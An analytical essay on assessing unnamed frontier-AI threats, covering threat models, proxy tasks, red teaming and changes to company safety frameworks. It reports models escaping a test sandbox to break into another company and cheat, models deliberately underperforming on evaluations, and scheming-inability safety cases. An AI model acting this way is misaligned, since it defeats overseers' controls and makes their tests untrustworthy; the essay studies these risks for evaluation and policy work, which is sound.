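# Whether threats no one has specified can be meaningfully assessed for frontier AI

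## What an assessment of an AI threat involves

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write text and code, answer questions in most academic fields and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. These abilities can also help someone with bad intentions or cause harm that nobody intended, so the companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities before release. The results affect whether a company releases a model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

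Testing usually begins with a description of a particular danger. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), major developers commonly describe the danger that their products could help to build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research. Dangers that nobody has described are harder to assess, and people disagree about whether anyone can assess them meaningfully. Some of that disagreement is about words, because "threat" and "assess" each have several meanings.

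### Threats, hazards and tests

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and with what result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines from the testing firm Pattern Labs, gives two examples from cybersecurity. In one, AI helps security experts build weapons that only states could build before. In the other, programmers with no background in security use AI to produce automated attack tools. The guidelines use the term "risk scenario" for a more detailed version that specifies the target, the time frame and so on, such as a talented developer who uses a language model to write ransomware quickly and sells it to several criminals. Because a threat can be described in more or less detail, it can be hard to say whether testers had described a particular one.

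In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss under bad conditions. A worn brake cable on a bicycle is a hazard even if the bicycle never crashes. A risk is a hazard together with the severity and likelihood of its outcome. In an example from Khlaaf (2023), *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the hazard is a language model whose text carries a bias that harms some groups more than others. The risk also includes a severity ("critical") and a likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten.

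Khlaaf also distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. Threat modelling belongs to security, so she thinks safety engineering methods may be better suited to harms that come from the AI system itself. AI researchers separate the two vocabularies less strictly. For example, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) treats the "hazardous events" of an international guide on safety standards as roughly what AI safety authors call a threat model.

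A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a task relevant to some harm. How readily the model does that task in ordinary use is a separate property, which testers call its propensity. Testers replace dangerous tasks, such as attacking a real power station, with safe stand-ins called proxy tasks.

### The usual procedure

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out how developers evaluate an existing model:

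1. Describe the threat, meaning the routes by which the model could cause harm.
2. Design proxy tasks that show whether the model could follow those routes.
3. Try to get the model to do the proxy tasks.
4. Act on the result. If the model succeeds, hold back its release or stop its training until someone has dealt with the risk.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses much the same chain for cyberattacks and presents it as an argument in which every claim needs supporting evidence.

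Gekker and colleagues illustrate most of this with one imaginary case. An official must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and worries that it could help people attack critical infrastructure such as the power supply. To describe the threat, the official makes that worry more specific. The official is concerned only with the coming year and one jurisdiction, so can exclude nuclear scenarios if the area has no nuclear plant. The potential attackers are insiders, specifically software developers who work at infrastructure facilities and have no security training.

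Narrowing the threat determines what is worth testing. An insider already knows the target, so a model that is good at researching a company from the outside adds little. The insider still needs a way to move from one machine on the internal network to the next while remaining able to run malicious code, so this is the ability to measure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the general point that how dangerous a skill is depends on whether the model provides something the actor lacks. The same model may help a novice very little and a well-equipped laboratory a great deal.

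For the proxy task, testers could use a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard format in security training. They hide a short piece of text on one machine in a practice network, start the model on another machine and see whether it can retrieve the text. Before running the test, they set a threshold at which the ability counts as dangerous. In the imaginary case, one possible threshold is code that would probably evade standard security software while spreading inside the network. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold during the design, because disagreement is much more damaging after the scores are in.

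A model's failure at the proxy task rules out the dangerous ability only if every system with that ability can also do the proxy task. Barnett and Thiergart say that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the real task. The inference fails if there is another way to do the dangerous task. For example, a model might be hopeless at moving between machines and still write the email that persuades a colleague to hand over a password.

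Getting the model to do the task, which testers call elicitation, takes work. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a low score may reflect refusal rather than inability. It may also reflect clumsy prompting, missing tools, or a model that underperforms on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes the usual remedies, including versions of a model that refuse less. High scores can also mislead. If the exercise was in the training data, the model may be reproducing a memorized solution. A model with internet access may look the solution up, but removing access makes the test unlike a real attack, since real attackers are online.

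Testing can show that a model is able to do a task, but even with good elicitation it can't show that the model is unable to, because other testers or other tasks might have gotten it to succeed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats measured ability as a lower bound on the model's real ability.

Company policy largely determines how a developer acts on the result, and many developers have published their policies in safety frameworks. The evidence behind the decision varies a lot in how much of the threat it covers. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of test. One measures a single bottleneck, a skill that experts believe an attacker would need to cause the harm. The other simulates a long stretch of the attack by having novices work through a safe version with and without the model. A cheaper option is to compare the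 new model's general test scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe. This comparison requires the least detail about any particular attack, but any oversight in the older model's assessment carries over to the new one.

All of this presupposes that the testers have thought of the threats that matter.

### What can be missing from a description

A threat model has an actor, a route and a result. When a threat has an unspecified route, the result is known, such as mass casualties, but nobody has described the particular way it would happen. A harm is unspecified if nobody has named that kind of harm.

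In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. This is the clearest recent case of an unspecified route to harm. According to the preliminary account that CSIS relays, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Cyberattack was already a familiar harm, but no one could have listed this exact path in advance because it depended on a flaw nobody knew about.

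How well this case fits depends on how much detail a specification needs. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart had already mentioned models that break out of their containment, so the general route was specified but the details were not. Most real cases are probably like this. A tester who lists "the model escapes from its test environment" as a threat can watch the exits but still won't know which one to watch most closely.

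Unspecified harms are harder to illustrate because naming one specifies it, so any example has to come from the past. A plausible candidate is emotional dependence on chatbots. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, cites an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists broke the story. The example is open to dispute, since novelists wrote about people falling in love with machines long before chatbots existed, and a harm that is new to journalists may not be new to everyone else. "Unspecified" therefore has to mean something like "not considered by anyone whose job was to test for harms", and even that is hard to check afterwards.

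Both cases differ from a threat that people have described in full but whose probability they don't know. One such threat is a novice using AI to make a biological weapon. The actor, route and result are all specified, and researchers have run experiments on parts of the route. CSIS reports one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, in which AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage practical work. The results are compatible because the first study tested writing a protocol and the second tested practical work. They give little basis for estimating the chance of an actual attack. The Frontier Model Forum says there is no established method for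 getting from such experiments to a real-world risk, and that every approach involves a lot of judgement under deep uncertainty.

More data might help in assessing whether a novice could use AI to make a weapon, but more imagination would not help much. For an unspecified threat, imagination helps more than data, at least at the start, because there is no obvious experiment to run until somebody has some idea of the threat.

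An "unknown unknown" is a gap in knowledge that nobody has noticed, unlike a question that people can state but can't answer. The term fits unspecified harms best. Anyone who fears a known harm can already suspect that there are ways it could happen that nobody has listed, so that gap has been noticed.

### Detecting, estimating, preparing

"Assessing" a threat can mean finding it, estimating its probability, or limiting the damage it would do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, similarly treats the identification, analysis and mitigation of risks as separate stages. Definitions of "assessment" vary. In the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), risk assessment means judging the severity and likelihood "of each identified risk", which rules out assessing an unidentified one. The Singapore AI Safety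 Institute also defines the goal of risk assessment as understanding severity and likelihood, yet under the same heading it calls for exploratory testing to catch risks that a model's developers are unaware of. Someone who says that unnamed threats can't be assessed may be making a claim about what is possible or may just be using the narrower definition.

Detecting a threat does not obviously require naming it in advance. Many developers use red teams, groups of people who attack a system to find its weak points. Bengio and colleagues note that a red team can work within one field or search open-endedly for new risks. A search is much more informative when it finds something, because, as they warn, finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

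Estimation requires more, because a probability has to be the probability of something. When only the route is unspecified, a forecaster can at least try to estimate the probability of an event such as mass casualties by any means. But if the harm itself is unspecified, the event is only "something else goes badly wrong", and it is far from clear what would count as that happening or how bad it would be.

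Preparation may require less than either. A ferry's lifeboats are useful whether the hull opens on a rock, on a drifting container or for a reason the owner has never thought of, and the owner can buy them without knowing the probability of that last reason. A crew member who notices water below deck can also raise the alarm without knowing where it is coming from. But an insurer would find it very hard to set a separate price for causes that nobody has imagined.

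Some precautions for AI, like lifeboats, can help against dangers no one has specified. A developer can release a model in stages, or keep it on its own servers and give users access over the internet, which makes it easier to intervene if unexpected harm occurs. Other precautions address only one danger. A filter for questions about pathogens, for example, doesn't help a user who has become dependent on a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues say only that the general measures can reduce "some unexpected risks".

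Asking whether anyone can assess an unspecified threat therefore means asking six separate questions, and a yes to one does not answer the other five.

| | Detect: can testers find it? | Estimate: can anyone give it a probability? | Prepare: can anyone limit the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified route (known harm, undescribed path) | | | |
| Unspecified harm (the kind of harm has no name yet) | | | |

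## The argument that a test needs a named threat

The case against testing for threats that nobody has described is short:

1. A test result is evidence about a risk only if some other result would have pointed the opposite way.
2. To say which results point which way, testers need a description of the harm and of the route to it.
3. For an unspecified threat, nobody has given either description.

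It follows that no test result is evidence about an unspecified threat. Suppose a laboratory asks a model 500 chemistry questions. If the laboratory is worried that the model could help a novice make a nerve agent, a high score is bad news and a low score is good news. But if it is worried about "something we haven't thought of", it's hard to say how either score is relevant.

People who build evaluations mostly work as if something like this were true. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessments to connect what testers observe to "specific threat models". Gekker and colleagues think it is best to design a test after threat modelling, and they want testers to explain why a model that crosses the danger threshold makes the threat more likely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the same order for misuse.

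All of this is advice on making tests useful for a decision, not a claim that testing without a threat model is meaningless. Gekker and colleagues concede that defining every threat model beforehand is "often unfeasible", and suggest refining the list while the tests are under development. Current practice therefore supports the weaker claim that a threat model makes results easier to interpret, but the stronger claim that tests are meaningless without one has to be justified by its premises.

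### Evidence has to be able to go either way

The premise about opposite results is hard to fault. In confirmation theory, the study of how evidence supports claims, a result E supports a claim C if E is more likely when C is true than when C is false. It follows that not getting E must count against C, because the probability of C before the test is an average over the possible results:

P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E)

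If one result would raise the probability, the other must lower it. But the two shifts can differ greatly in size, which matters a lot for open-ended testing.

The standard is also hard to apply, even when the threat is named. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind had argued that a model would need both stealth and an understanding of its own situation to do this, and that Gemini did badly on tests of both. The reviewers asked how much more likely the bad scores were if Gemini lacked these abilities than if it had them. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacks the abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it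 lacks them in real use. They declined to publish numbers because the probabilities would be highly subjective. The two people who did the exercise valued the process but found its outputs "not directly useful".

So anyone who rejects open-ended testing because its results don't clearly favour one side would have to reject a lot of ordinary testing too.

### What a named harm can do without a route

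The second premise requires a harm and a route, and I see no good reason to require both. A shopkeeper who counts the till every evening will notice a theft without knowing how the thief did it.

The review of DeepMind's argument works in much this way. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Then they looked for ways to cause such harm that DeepMind's threat model had left out. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to a privileged system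 and the ordinary checks failed, so no stealth was needed.

Knight Capital's loss looks too small to meet the reviewers' own definition. But a reader can notice this only by checking the loss against that definition, which does not specify any route to harm.

However, this tested DeepMind's threat model, not Gemini. Testing a model requires a task, and most tasks have a route built into them. The Frontier Model Forum's threat simulations avoid part of this problem. Novices work through a long stretch of an attack, so the test doesn't depend on experts having guessed correctly which single skill holds attackers back. But the simulations still follow a core sequence of steps, so a novice who would have found a completely different route has little chance to show it.

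The premise is much stronger for unspecified harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that a model has a harm rate only relative to a scoring rule, which settles which outputs count as harmful. A judge who flags borderline answers will get a higher rate from the same model than one who doesn't. So if nobody has named the harm, there is no scoring rule and no rate to estimate.

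One partial way around this is to define harm by its size. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential case for testing models for dangerous abilities, describes extreme risks as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. That covers any kind of harm that eventually causes deaths or financial losses on that scale, which emotional dependence on chatbots might never do. The paper also includes severe disruption to the social and political order, which covers more kinds of harm, but sensible people could disagree about whether it had happened.

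### Tests that bear on threats they were not designed for

The third premise is false when only the route to a harm is unspecified, because the harm itself has a description. Even when a threat has no description at all, a test designed for something else may still bear on it.

General ability matters for nearly every threat. According to the Frontier Model Forum, scores in mathematical reasoning, scientific understanding and general problem-solving correlate strongly with performance in specialized fields, which ideally lets developers draw conclusions about dangerous fields without testing each one exhaustively. A model that loses track of a three-step instruction is unlikely to help much with an attack, whether or not anyone has listed it.

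That is evidence about unspecified threats, but it is lacking for the most capable models, where people most want it. The Forum thinks a comparison with older models can usually settle the matter for models behind the frontier, but the most capable model of its time has no stronger predecessor that has already proved safe. The Forum also warns that a model can gain a qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer, while scoring worse on older tests. General scores may also fail to reveal unusual strengths. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart's second paper of 2024, gives the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might spot biological threats that humans miss.

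### Finding something and finding nothing

Suppose testers with no particular danger in mind give a model an ordinary office job, and the model emails a customer to ask for a password. The testers can still see that this is bad, and they can describe the harm and the route within a minute of reading the email. So the second premise fails if it means the description must come before the test.

A defender of the premise can reasonably answer that deciding afterwards what counts as alarming invites mistakes. Long records of model behaviour contain plenty of strange material, and anyone who reads enough of it will find something worrying. The sensible response is to treat a surprise as a lead, describe it, and then test for it in the usual way. Shevlane and colleagues recommend roughly this approach after release, with developers monitoring for behaviour that nobody anticipated and then designing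 new evaluations based on what they see.

Finding nothing, by contrast, may be only weak evidence of safety, because a search can miss dangers that exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious danger nobody has described, and that an open-ended search would find such a danger one time in five and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds something, the probability rises to 100%. If it finds nothing, the probability drops only to about 8%. If the search could find nine such dangers in ten, a clean result would lower the probability to about 1%.

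How reassuring a clean result is therefore depends on how good the search is, and we have little basis for judging that when nobody has described the dangers. I think this is the most important thing the critics get right. It limits how reassuring a clean result can be, but it doesn't show that the search was pointless, because the search could have found something.

Clean results can mislead even when the threat has a name. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart's second paper, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows in a standard test. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

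Security certification has the same difficulty. *SoK* (2026), a study of how products fail evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard for IT security, finds that evaluators have more trouble testing and proving what a product will never do than what it does. An evaluator has to be able to stage the forbidden event, and the product then has to reject it for the right reason. A device that rejects a forged certificate with an unrelated error message, for example, hasn't passed. Correct rejections also often leave little visible trace. An evaluator can't set up this kind of test without knowing what the forbidden event is.

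*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for an AI treaty, reports Righetti's view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer biology questions and still be unable to help a non-expert build a weapon.

Both views can be correct, because they concern different tests. Righetti's example is a test that is easier than the real task, so a model that fails the test presumably can't do the task either. This inference works only if someone knows what the real task is. For an unspecified threat, nobody can say which tests are easier versions of it, so a model's failure on a test is no longer reassuring. The same review reports the UK AI Security Institute's position that evaluations can't currently certify that a system is "safe".

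### Possibilities without limit

Someone could accept all of this and still think that looking for unnamed threats is a bad use of time. The search never finishes, so there is no natural limit to the resources it uses. Testers with no target will raise false alarms. No developer can refute the claim that "this model may be dangerous in a way you haven't considered". Similar concerns may help explain why OpenAI's policy uses measurability as a criterion for the risks it tracks.

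In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) studied claims like this in the debate over nanotechnology and called them mere possibility arguments. In the negative version, A can lead to B, B should not happen, and therefore nobody should do A. The trouble is that people can produce an unlimited number of these arguments. For example, almost any action or failure to act could start a social conflict that ends in a war.

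Hansson thinks such arguments are sometimes reasonable. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, it is reasonable to tell him that it could be loaded, even with no reason to think it is. It is much less persuasive to argue that research on tiny devices that carry drugs to an organ should stop because they might turn out to be toxic years later, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

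He proposes two tests for sorting these arguments:

- **Alternative effects.** Is an opposite effect of the same action at least as plausible, and at least as important? Insect-sized flying robots could carry out attacks, but they could also gather intelligence that makes war less likely.
- **Alternative causes.** Is the bad outcome just as plausible without the action? Nanotechnology could widen the gap between rich and poor, but so could nearly any useful new technology.

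The bare claim that a frontier model could cause some harm nobody has thought of is weak, because the model could also prevent such a harm, and a new kind of battery could cause one too. The claim needs a reason that applies to frontier AI in particular. Shevlane and colleagues offer a fairly good one, which is that these models often turn out to have abilities their developers didn't foresee. For example, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it significantly better. Hansson also counts novelty and effects with no limit in space or time as signs of a serious case. Frontier models are fairly new, and companies release them to much of the world at once.

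Hansson's work also counts against testing only for named threats. One of the two fallacies he warns about is reasoning only from possibilities that someone has already raised, and a testing programme limited to a list of threats does that. In *Evaluating the Uncertainties* (2016), he argues against decision rules that exclude whole types of information, because what people can safely ignore differs from one decision to the next. A rule to ignore any threat without a description seems to be such a rule.

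He doesn't offer a way to calculate these risks. According to the description of Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn's 2016 collection, *The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis*, conventional risk analysis "presupposes that the risks have been identified". Where people doubt they have been, as with proposals to cool the climate by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere, the book examines the arguments systematically.

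I think the pistol warning is persuasive partly because the person holding the pistol loses nothing by putting it down. A week of open-ended probing costs a developer little, so the mere possibility of a threat may be reason enough to do it. Cancelling a model means giving up a lot, including benefits that nobody has described either, so it needs a better reason. The fear of limitless cost is therefore a reason to give the search a budget. Nobody can refute the claim that some danger remains, but people can check whether a particular search method finds dangers that someone else has planted.

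### One premise, two policies

Someone who believes that tests reveal nothing about undescribed threats might conclude that developers should leave those threats out of their assessments. Barnett and Thiergart hold nearly the same belief but conclude that development may have to stop.

Shevlane and colleagues had already listed "unknown threat models" among the limitations of evaluation in 2023. They argued that anticipating every plausible path to extreme risk is hard, especially when a highly capable model might find creative ones. They advised covering as many plausible threats as possible and treating evaluation as necessary but not sufficient.

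Barnett and Thiergart are more demanding. They want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. For models that already exist, they discuss three assumptions, and their verdict on each depends on who might cause the harm:

| Assumption | People misusing the model | The model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant threat | Perhaps justifiable | Substantially harder, since an AI may notice routes that humans don't |
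| A model that can't do the proxy task can't do the dangerous one | Perhaps justifiable, with enough expertise | Unclear how, since an AI may succeed in inhuman ways |
| Testers have drawn out the model's full ability | Perhaps justifiable, if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how, since a model may underperform on purpose |

The misuse column is more hopeful because testers only have to think of everything that attackers could think of. This concedes a lot to the idea that people can manage threats without a complete list, though the second paper doubts that anyone meets even this lower standard today. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a hostile state. If a developer publishes its model or a thief copies it, attackers can study it as closely as the testers did.

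Predicting the dangers of future models takes more assumptions. Developers look for early warning signs, which are abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the dangerous ability depends on the earlier one, the gap between them is wide enough for a test to fall inside it, and developers track everything that makes models more capable. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers can't at present rigorously justify the first two assumptions, though the tracking may be feasible. They also consider it infeasible to justify assuming that testers have covered every future threat from autonomous AI.

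They still want developers to run the tests, because the results are informative about what a model can do. But they rule out using the results to argue that a model is safe when nobody has justified the assumptions. For high-risk systems, they want development to stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability.

The two policies differ on who has the burden of proof. If regulators must prove danger, a threat that can't be tested for is never grounds for restricting a model, but if developers must prove safety, the same threat is grounds for blocking every model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes the same split. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as is common in other high-risk industries. The premise about testing can't settle who should have the burden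 of proof, so neither side should present its policy as a consequence of how tests work.

Barnett and Thiergart say little about how restrictive their rule would be. By their own account, nobody knows how to justify the assumptions for autonomous AI, so the rule comes close to banning any system that regulators class as high-risk. For future models, they would let a developer give a robust argument that the model won't be able to exploit threats nobody anticipated, instead of mapping every threat. Low general ability might provide that argument for a weak model, but it is much less clear what would provide it for a frontier model.

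### Replies since 2025

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) answers Barnett and Thiergart directly. It accepts that tests may underestimate a model and proposes treating the results as lower bounds and adding conservative safety margins. This is reasonable when the right test gives too low a score. If a model scores 40% on a hacking test, a cautious developer can act as if it had scored 70%. But the developer can't do this for an unlisted threat, because there is no score to add a margin to.

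Other replies try to improve the list. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has a checklist that asks developers to mark each step of an argument that depends on having identified all the relevant cases, and to include at least one threat that nobody in the literature is discussing. This is an easy way to prompt some imagination, and I expect it to help a bit. But writing the threat down gives it a description, and the remaining threats are still undescribed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites Barnett and Thiergart and treats test results as partial evidence to feed into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events with probabilities attached. This makes the uncertainty explicit, but only for events that someone has put in the diagram.

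The reviewers of DeepMind's argument recommend that outsiders draw up their own routes to harm and compare them with the developer's. Working separately at first keeps the outsiders from absorbing the developer's assumptions. The review took six people about a day a week for three months and found important gaps, such as harm caused by unreliability rather than scheming. A second list still includes only threats that someone thought of, but where the two lists differ, at least one is incomplete.

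I think the most promising reply relies less on tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety argument for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, and collects objections to it. One objection is that an AI may use strategies with no human analogue, in which case comparing it with humans understates the risk. According to the study, many of the objections would defeat an argument based only on what the AI can't do. They weaken this argument less because it also relies heavily on controls over the AI.

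Controls can help against threats that nobody foresaw, but they also have weaknesses that nobody foresaw. The isolated environment that OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 was one such control.

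## What company policies and regulations say about unnamed threats

Companies and lawmakers have to take a position on unnamed threats, because a company that publishes a safety framework must decide which dangers to include and a legislature must define the harms a law applies to. OpenAI promised in 2023 to look for dangers nobody had named, dropped the promise in 2025, and began rewriting its framework again in 2026.

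### OpenAI's promise of 2023

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework and said it would track four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each category had a scale from low to critical. OpenAI called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made the search for "unknown unknowns" one of the framework's five main elements.

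OpenAI promised to run a continual process for identifying new categories of catastrophic risk. It would keep asking whether its list needed another category and how to grade it, follow outside research, and watch for misuse of its products. These steps are more likely to detect a danger that has already shown some sign, in a paper or in users' behaviour, than one that has not.

An unnamed danger also had no grade, and OpenAI's release rule depended on grades. The company would deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or lower in the tracked categories after safeguards. So an unnamed danger could hold back a release only after someone had named it and OpenAI had added it to those categories.

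The four categories covered some threats that nobody had named. OpenAI had chosen them as a minimal set of tripwires for any catastrophe it could "reasonably envision". A model that can copy itself to other computers and pay its own bills is worrying whatever it does next, so a tripwire on autonomy covers many routes to catastrophe that nobody has described. The categories don't cover a disaster that requires none of the four abilities.

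### The five criteria of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this document with a second version. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

| Criterion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
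| Severe | A plausible threat model ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or at that cost, using existing tools (such as those of 2021) |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy |

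Three categories passed: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The "plausible" criterion excludes unnamed threats before the "measurable" criterion applies. If experts agreed that a model might somehow help to kill thousands of people, but nobody could say how, there would be no identified causal pathway and therefore no tracked category. The company's policy thus comes close to adopting the premise that a test needs both a harm and a route to it.

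OpenAI softened this with a new tier of "research categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. The five categories are acting autonomously over long periods, underperforming on purpose in tests, replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological threats. For each, OpenAI says it will develop threat models, work on ways to measure the capability, and publish summaries where feasible. Two of the five concern the assessment itself, since a model that underperforms on purpose makes every other score unreliable. OpenAI proposes to find a way of testing that overcomes the underperformance, or else to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

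The research categories are a sensible place for threats that people can name but can't yet test for, though they don't cover unnamed threats.

The top level of OpenAI's scale does include unspecified routes to harm, though. A "High" capability increases existing risks, while a "Critical" one creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out new attack strategies when given only a general goal. Testers can check whether a model invents such attacks even though nobody can list them in advance.

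OpenAI has since made that judgement about a real model, concluding in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended systems through them, without human direction. OpenAI identified the harm without specifying the routes to it, and its evidence was the model's ability to find routes of its own. This is a fairly good counterexample to the claim that assessment requires a described route, unless "it finds some flaw and exploits it" already counts as a description.

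OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a risk category partly because very fast AI research could produce new risks faster than the company could identify them. The possibility of unnamed risks therefore helps justify this category, even though OpenAI's criteria keep those risks from having a category of their own.

### Two critics of the change

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, welcomed the removal of the old promise. In a footnote to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that the promise "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". He still criticizes OpenAI in the post, calling the company very untrustworthy on safety and describing as poor some of the evidence it proposes to use to show that a model is safe.

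Stein-Perlman doesn't explain why the promise never made sense, but he may have meant that a company can't grade a category with nothing in it. That would be a fair objection to grading unknown threats, but a weaker objection to searching for them. His other complaint, that OpenAI ignored the promise, is about the company's conduct. He makes the same complaint about a commitment in the 2023 framework to have independent auditors check OpenAI's scorecards.

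The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the opposite view in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thinks OpenAI now plans to revise the framework only once an unknown danger becomes known, which defeats the purpose of having an "unknown unknowns" category, since it was meant to make people take such dangers seriously before anyone had identified them. He had earlier given a late-2023 version of GPT-4 a rough 2.2 for unknown unknowns on a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), slightly higher than his score for any named category. It is unclear what evidence would raise or lower that score.

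If the dispute is about the 2023 text, it is smaller than it looks. The old process also ended with OpenAI adding a named category to a list, and the company still reviews its list periodically or when it learns something significant. The main loss is the standing commitment to search for threats not yet on the list. If Stein-Perlman is right that OpenAI ignored this commitment, dropping it changed little in practice, though it removed a promise that outsiders could have held the company to.

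Mowshowitz has a better argument about preparation. He thinks it is hopeless to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", and he shows that OpenAI also relies on lists when it chooses safeguards. The company identifies the plausible ways a harm could happen, then picks safeguards for each. For models that might act against people's wishes, it asks for a demonstration that the safeguards deal with all "plausible known vectors". A route nobody thought of is therefore missing from the tests and may be missing from the defences too.

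That isn't true of every safeguard. One option on OpenAI's list is to deny a model the access it would need to cause harm. If the isolation holds, a model with no connection to the outside world can't use any route through one, whether or not anyone has described that route.

OpenAI also dropped persuasion, a risk it had already named and given a scale. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle it by other means, such as restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse. Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for the exclusion, the criterion that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which he traces to an earlier framework from Meta. He objects that a sufficiently persuasive system could talk people out of undoing the damage. The exclusion shows that a harm can fall outside the criteria for reasons unrelated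 to whether anyone has described it.

### What other developers promise

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for the organization SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria. They published supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree.

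The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion.

| | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
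| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

In a study by Stelling and colleagues, most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, which the study associates with open-ended red teaming. The study found that the companies' frameworks concentrate on predefined categories, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and do not set out a process for detecting new threats.

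Many companies may not have gotten around to unknown risks, or may have preferred not to commit themselves. The other scores make it doubtful that the industry considered open-ended searching and rejected it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, though nobody thinks internal audit is conceptually confused.

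Cohere, which mainly sells AI to businesses, is an exception because it explains why it leaves some risks out of its framework. It says they often lack clear threat models. This puts the objection to testing for unnamed threats into practice. But a company could instead respond to the lack of a clear threat model by working on one, as OpenAI says it does with its research categories.

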